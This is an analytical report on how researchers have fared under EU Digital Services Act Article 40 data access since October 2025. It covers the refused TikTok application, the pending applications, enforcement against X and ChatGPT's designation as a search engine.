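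Annabell examined ten submissions on the draft delegated act and the catalogues that platforms published from November 2025. The submissions covered 15 of the 25 designated services. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, whereas X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data. In the catalogues, Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and APIs, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu listed mainly numerical measures. Zalando's catalogue had the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on moderation.

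Annabell is right that the delegated act does not define "data". It defines eight other terms, and the GDPR definitions it borrows cover only personal data. But the final text gives little support to the narrow readings. The examples in Recital 13, such as individual viewing histories and change logs, go well beyond aggregated figures. The Irish regulator's FAQ is broader still: "Any type of data may be requested", provided the request meets the seven conditions. The European Commission did not write into the act the limits that companies wanted in their 2024 submissions.

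The regulator's statement leaves two disputes open. The first is whether internal documents count as data. TikTok could accept that researchers may request any type of data and still argue that an internal memo on why it chose a ranking formula is not data. Seiling and colleagues think internal documents are covered, and *Seeing in the dark* argues for a broad reading that includes "system-level data", meaning information about how the whole platform works. But the FAQ is not binding and does not mention internal documents. The second dispute is over data that a platform could easily record but doesn't keep. If TikTok deletes its scores after 30 days, it has a good objection to a request for last year's scores. The law does not clearly settle whether the regulator could make TikTok keep next month's scores, which Meta might call creating new data.

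Annabell's concern is more convincing as a prediction about how people will apply. An application has to specify the format and scope of the data, which is much easier for a dataset in the catalogue than for a document that may not exist. A team with limited time and funding therefore has good reason to choose from the catalogue. The Portuguese researchers could probably use it to describe the viewing histories precisely enough, but they might have to guess what TikTok records when requesting the log of changes to the recommender system.

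## The first applications and decisions (October 2025 to December 2026)

The DSA data access portal opened on 28 October 2025. That day, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for data from TikTok. Coimisiún na Meán refused their application on 19 February 2026. Two of the applicants, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, then described what had gone wrong in an article for the DSA Observatory, an Amsterdam research project that monitors the law.

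### A refused study of paid politics on TikTok

The team studies how money drives political and commercial content on social media. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, live streams of political content and undisclosed payments to influencers seemed to give some candidates an unfair boost on TikTok. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks in December 2024. The researchers wanted to measure the risks of such paid content and find out how openly people disclosed the payments and how TikTok and its users applied the platform's rules.

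Some of the data they requested, such as posts with particular hashtags or from particular accounts, was public but hard to collect because of faults in TikTok's research API. The rest, which was not public, included records of videos that people had reshared outside TikTok, reported content, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its community standards.

These applicants knew the law better than most. Two had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40 at the European Research Council, an EU research funder, and their data management plans followed standards that had worked in their grant applications. They filed with the Dutch coordinator, which passed the application to the Irish regulator. The refusal came 78 working days after they filed, counting Irish public holidays. That is just within the limit of 80, so the Irish regulator seems to have counted the time the file spent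 in the Netherlands.

The application failed on five of the seven conditions. According to Goanta and Iamnitchi, the team had not:

- proved their status as researchers;
- said enough about their independence from commercial interests;
- shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements;
- justified the data and the time frames;
- explained what they would publish, given the data protection concerns.

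The two remaining conditions are the disclosure of funding and the purpose of the research. The regulator therefore seems to have accepted that paid political content was a suitable subject for research on systemic risk. It objected to the evidence about the researchers and their handling of the data.

The first failure was that the applicants' proof of university employment was in neither English nor Irish. This should have been the easiest failure to avoid, because they worked at universities full time. They had assumed that Dutch administrative law would cover an application filed in the Netherlands, but the Irish regulator made the only formal decision, under Irish law.

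### Is the burden of proof too heavy?

Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application under Article 40 is a legal procedure with an "incredibly high burden of proof". Academics mostly judge each other's grant applications, but researchers applying under Article 40 ask a public authority to make a legal demand that a company can challenge in court, so their evidence must be able to withstand a challenge. They now advise researchers to treat the application as the whole university's and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. If several universities take part, they also need contracts with each other and an agreement on who is liable if the data leaks.

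The authors don't think the burden is unfair. They point out that the data can reveal some of European society's most serious weaknesses, and say that as citizens they would be disappointed if researchers could get it without strict safeguards.

This argument is convincing for some of the requested data. Reported content can include posts TikTok removed as illegal, as well as false accusations against innocent people. A leak could seriously harm those people, so it makes sense to demand detailed security plans and a good reason for every month of data. The argument is much weaker for TikTok's enforcement guidelines, which contain little or no personal data. TikTok may want to keep them confidential, but that calls for different precautions. Because the team requested both in one application, it had to meet the standard for the most sensitive material. A request for the guidelines alone might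 have been easier to approve.

The language rule doesn't protect anyone's data. The regulator needs to be able to read the evidence, but it could have asked for translations under its power to request more information. Goanta and Iamnitchi don't mention any such request. Translations alone would not have been enough, because the application had four other failures, but an applicant with only this problem shouldn't have to start again.

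The team also had little guidance. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) dates from December, more than a month after they applied. MLex reported the publication of the longer guidance on 20 February, the day after the refusal. Goanta and Iamnitchi admit that they applied too early, partly to test the procedure, and warn that poorly prepared applications take up space in a long queue. Someone had to apply first, though, and other researchers could learn from this refusal only because the applicants wrote about it.

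### 49 applications by May 2026

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission and a group of national coordinators held a roundtable with the platforms to prepare for the first data requests. Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by then, according to the Commission. Most were for data from social media platforms, and their subjects included the spread of illegal content, the transparency of advertising and AI features.

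This is far below what the Irish regulator's survey had suggested a year earlier. The 103 respondents who expected to apply had planned 448 applications in the first six months. After almost seven months, researchers everywhere had submitted about a ninth of that number.

The low May count doesn't prove that researchers have lost interest. The survey recorded what a small, self-selected group intended to do, while the count covered all applications actually submitted, each with supporting documents. Some researchers may also have waited for the guidance or for news of the first decisions, which is roughly what Goanta and Iamnitchi now recommend.

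The subjects are also hard to compare, because the Commission gave examples without saying how many applications concerned each one. It mentioned illegal content first, though only 7 per cent of survey respondents named that as their main risk. Another example, "AI features", is not one of the risks in Article 34, and a study of an AI feature could concern elections, children or the media.

In the first week of the new rules, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies the effects of algorithms on society, requested data on Google's AI Overviews. These are AI-generated answers that Google places above its ordinary search results. AlgorithmWatch wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the overview and stay on Google. It presents the study as one of media pluralism because news sites could lose readers and income if far fewer people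 click through. Totals would answer much of its question, so the privacy risks should be smaller than in the TikTok case.

### No approvals by mid-September

According to the law firm Matheson, the regulator had issued no reasoned requests by early June 2026. Matheson knew of one reported refusal and expected the first reasoned request soon.

Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants, gave a talk on the DSA in Hamburg on 16 September. No application for vetted access had succeeded by then, according to the notes on her talk that Bruns published as *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

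Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), however, wrote on 4 September in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to investigate AI Overviews. They mentioned this only in passing and may have meant that AlgorithmWatch had applied for access. Weller's account is more likely to be right because she was speaking directly about the state of applications, although it comes from someone else's notes.

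If she is right, the delay is long. The 80 working days for an application filed on 19 May ended around 10 September, so all 49 applications should have received a decision by the time Weller spoke, unless a coordinator had extended the deadline or the applicants had withdrawn. None had been approved. AlgorithmWatch's 80 days had run out in late February.

Bruns gives a likely explanation. Coordinators examine applications very closely and go back to the researchers several times before they consider approval. This is more helpful than an immediate refusal, and it might have saved the Dutch team from its language mistake, but several rounds of questions can easily use up the 80 days. Weller's list of requirements was also demanding and included a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment and compliance with ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards for information security.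 A small research group probably doesn't have staff who know these standards, though a large university may.

By mid-September 2026, vetted access had therefore led to at least one formal refusal and no data. The position in early December is less certain, because coordinators may have approved applications during the autumn. If they did, the portal should contain a summary of each request.

### Staff and court cases

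Goanta and Iamnitchi sympathise with the Irish regulator, which they say has to carry most of the administrative burden with limited resources. The regulator as a whole grew from 40 to 200 people in its first two years and wanted to reach more than 300, according to Coimisiún na Meán's December 2025 job advertisement, *Assistant Director, Vetted Researchers*.

Coimisiún na Meán was still hiring for vetted access after applications began to arrive. Its advertisement for an *Assistant Director, Vetted Researchers, AP* closed on 8 September 2025, seven weeks before the portal opened. In December it advertised a post with the same title, on an 18-month contract. It may have failed to fill the first post or wanted a second person. It then advertised for a case manager to assess applications, with a deadline of 1 April 2026, five months after the first applications. Anyone hired through that advertisement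 arrived too late to work on the Dutch case.

A shortage of staff probably explains only part of the delay. The Commission did not say how many of the 49 applications concerned Irish-based services. If the share was 71 per cent, as in the survey, the Irish regulator had about 35, or five a month. That is not many for an organisation of its size, but each application is difficult. Matheson points out that the regulator has to deal with researchers, their institutions, the platform and possibly outside experts and a mediator. It must judge whether the research would contribute to the understanding of a systemic risk, and consider other laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. Nobody has done this before, so the first few decisions should take longer than later ones.

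The regulator also has reason to be careful, because the companies it supervises are willing to take it to court. In July 2026, Meta sought a court order to stop two inquiries, opened months earlier, into the recommender feeds on Facebook and Instagram (The Irish Times, *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*, 2026). In October, X lost a High Court case in which it argued that the regulator had exceeded its powers in dealing with users' complaints (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026).

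Although neither case concerns Article 40, a company that goes to court over complaints may well do so over its ranking data, and Matheson expects case law on vetted access to develop quickly. If a company did sue, the regulator would have to defend both its choice of researcher and its description of the data. Thorough initial checks make a request easier to defend but lengthen the wait for researchers.

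### The fine on X

In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data. The Commission found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example by scraping, and that X's application process created unnecessary barriers. The decision also covered the blue checkmarks that X sells to users and its archive of advertisements. The Commission has not yet had to fine a platform for refusing a reasoned request.

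The European Commission found against X even though the platform had a procedure for researchers, because X's terms and the procedure itself kept them from the data in practice. The same reasoning could apply to a platform that accepts a reasoned request but then makes the data almost impossible to use, for instance by providing a secure environment so slow that researchers can't finish their analysis. The decision on X doesn't settle such a case, since public data and vetted access come under different paragraphs of Article 40. But after the May roundtable, the Commission promised to monitor vetted access just as it had enforced access to public data.

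A breach of the vetted-access rules should in some ways be easier to prove than a breach of the rules on public data. For public data, the Commission may have to examine a platform's whole application process, whereas a reasoned request states exactly what the platform must provide and by when. A platform that has provided nothing by that date can dispute little unless it has asked for an amendment or gone to court.

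Slow enforcement is a bigger problem. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took almost two years to reach a decision. A researcher on a three-year contract could not wait that long for data. The threat of a fine may persuade platforms to cooperate, but a fine comes too late to help a particular study. The Commission can settle a case without a fine by accepting binding commitments from a company, as it did with AliExpress. Settling may get researchers their data sooner.

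### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first generative AI service to be designated as one. The DSA has no category for chatbots, but it defines a search engine as a service that can in principle search all websites, and ChatGPT can search the web to answer a question. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

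Ireland is responsible because OpenAI Ireland Limited, ChatGPT's EU company, is based in Dublin, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission*, a news report on the designation. The European Commission has given OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so researchers cannot rely on Article 40 for its data before then.

The public-data route will probably be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network. Anyone can see posts on TikTok, but most ChatGPT answers go only to the person who asked. Researchers can ask their own questions and record the answers, much as others use test accounts on TikTok, but they can't see the answers other users get.

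Vetted access could fill this gap. Vermeulen and Lemoine are particularly interested in how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, because this affects which publishers people see. A researcher could request records of which websites ChatGPT found for a sample of election questions, which ones it cited and how often users clicked on them. The results of any A/B tests of link displays would show whether a design choice sends fewer people to news sites. AlgorithmWatch wants to know something similar about Google. OpenAI has also announced advertising in ChatGPT in Europe, so researchers could study whether advertisements affect children or political debate.

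It is less clear whether researchers could get data on conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. If a team wanted to study how it responds to teenagers who describe an eating disorder, OpenAI could object that only the search function is a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine answer that Article 34 also covers risks from a service's "related systems", which arguably include the chat function, and that the design of the underlying model affects the search answers in any case. Their argument is plausible, particularly as the designation doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, but they acknowledge that the Commission hasn't yet decided the status of the chat function. An application for such data could force the Irish regulator to take a position before the Commission does.

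Even if the law covers these conversations, they would be among the hardest data to obtain. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work, and removing a name doesn't hide the person if the text identifies them. Researchers would have to explain why they need the full text rather than, for example, counts of how often ChatGPT recommended professional help. They would also have to describe data that few outsiders understand. Researchers know much less about search engines' internal data than about social networks', according to Bruns, and the platforms' data catalogues have so far been superficial.

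A team that applies in the first days of January 2027 should receive a decision by about the end of April, unless the regulator extends the deadline.
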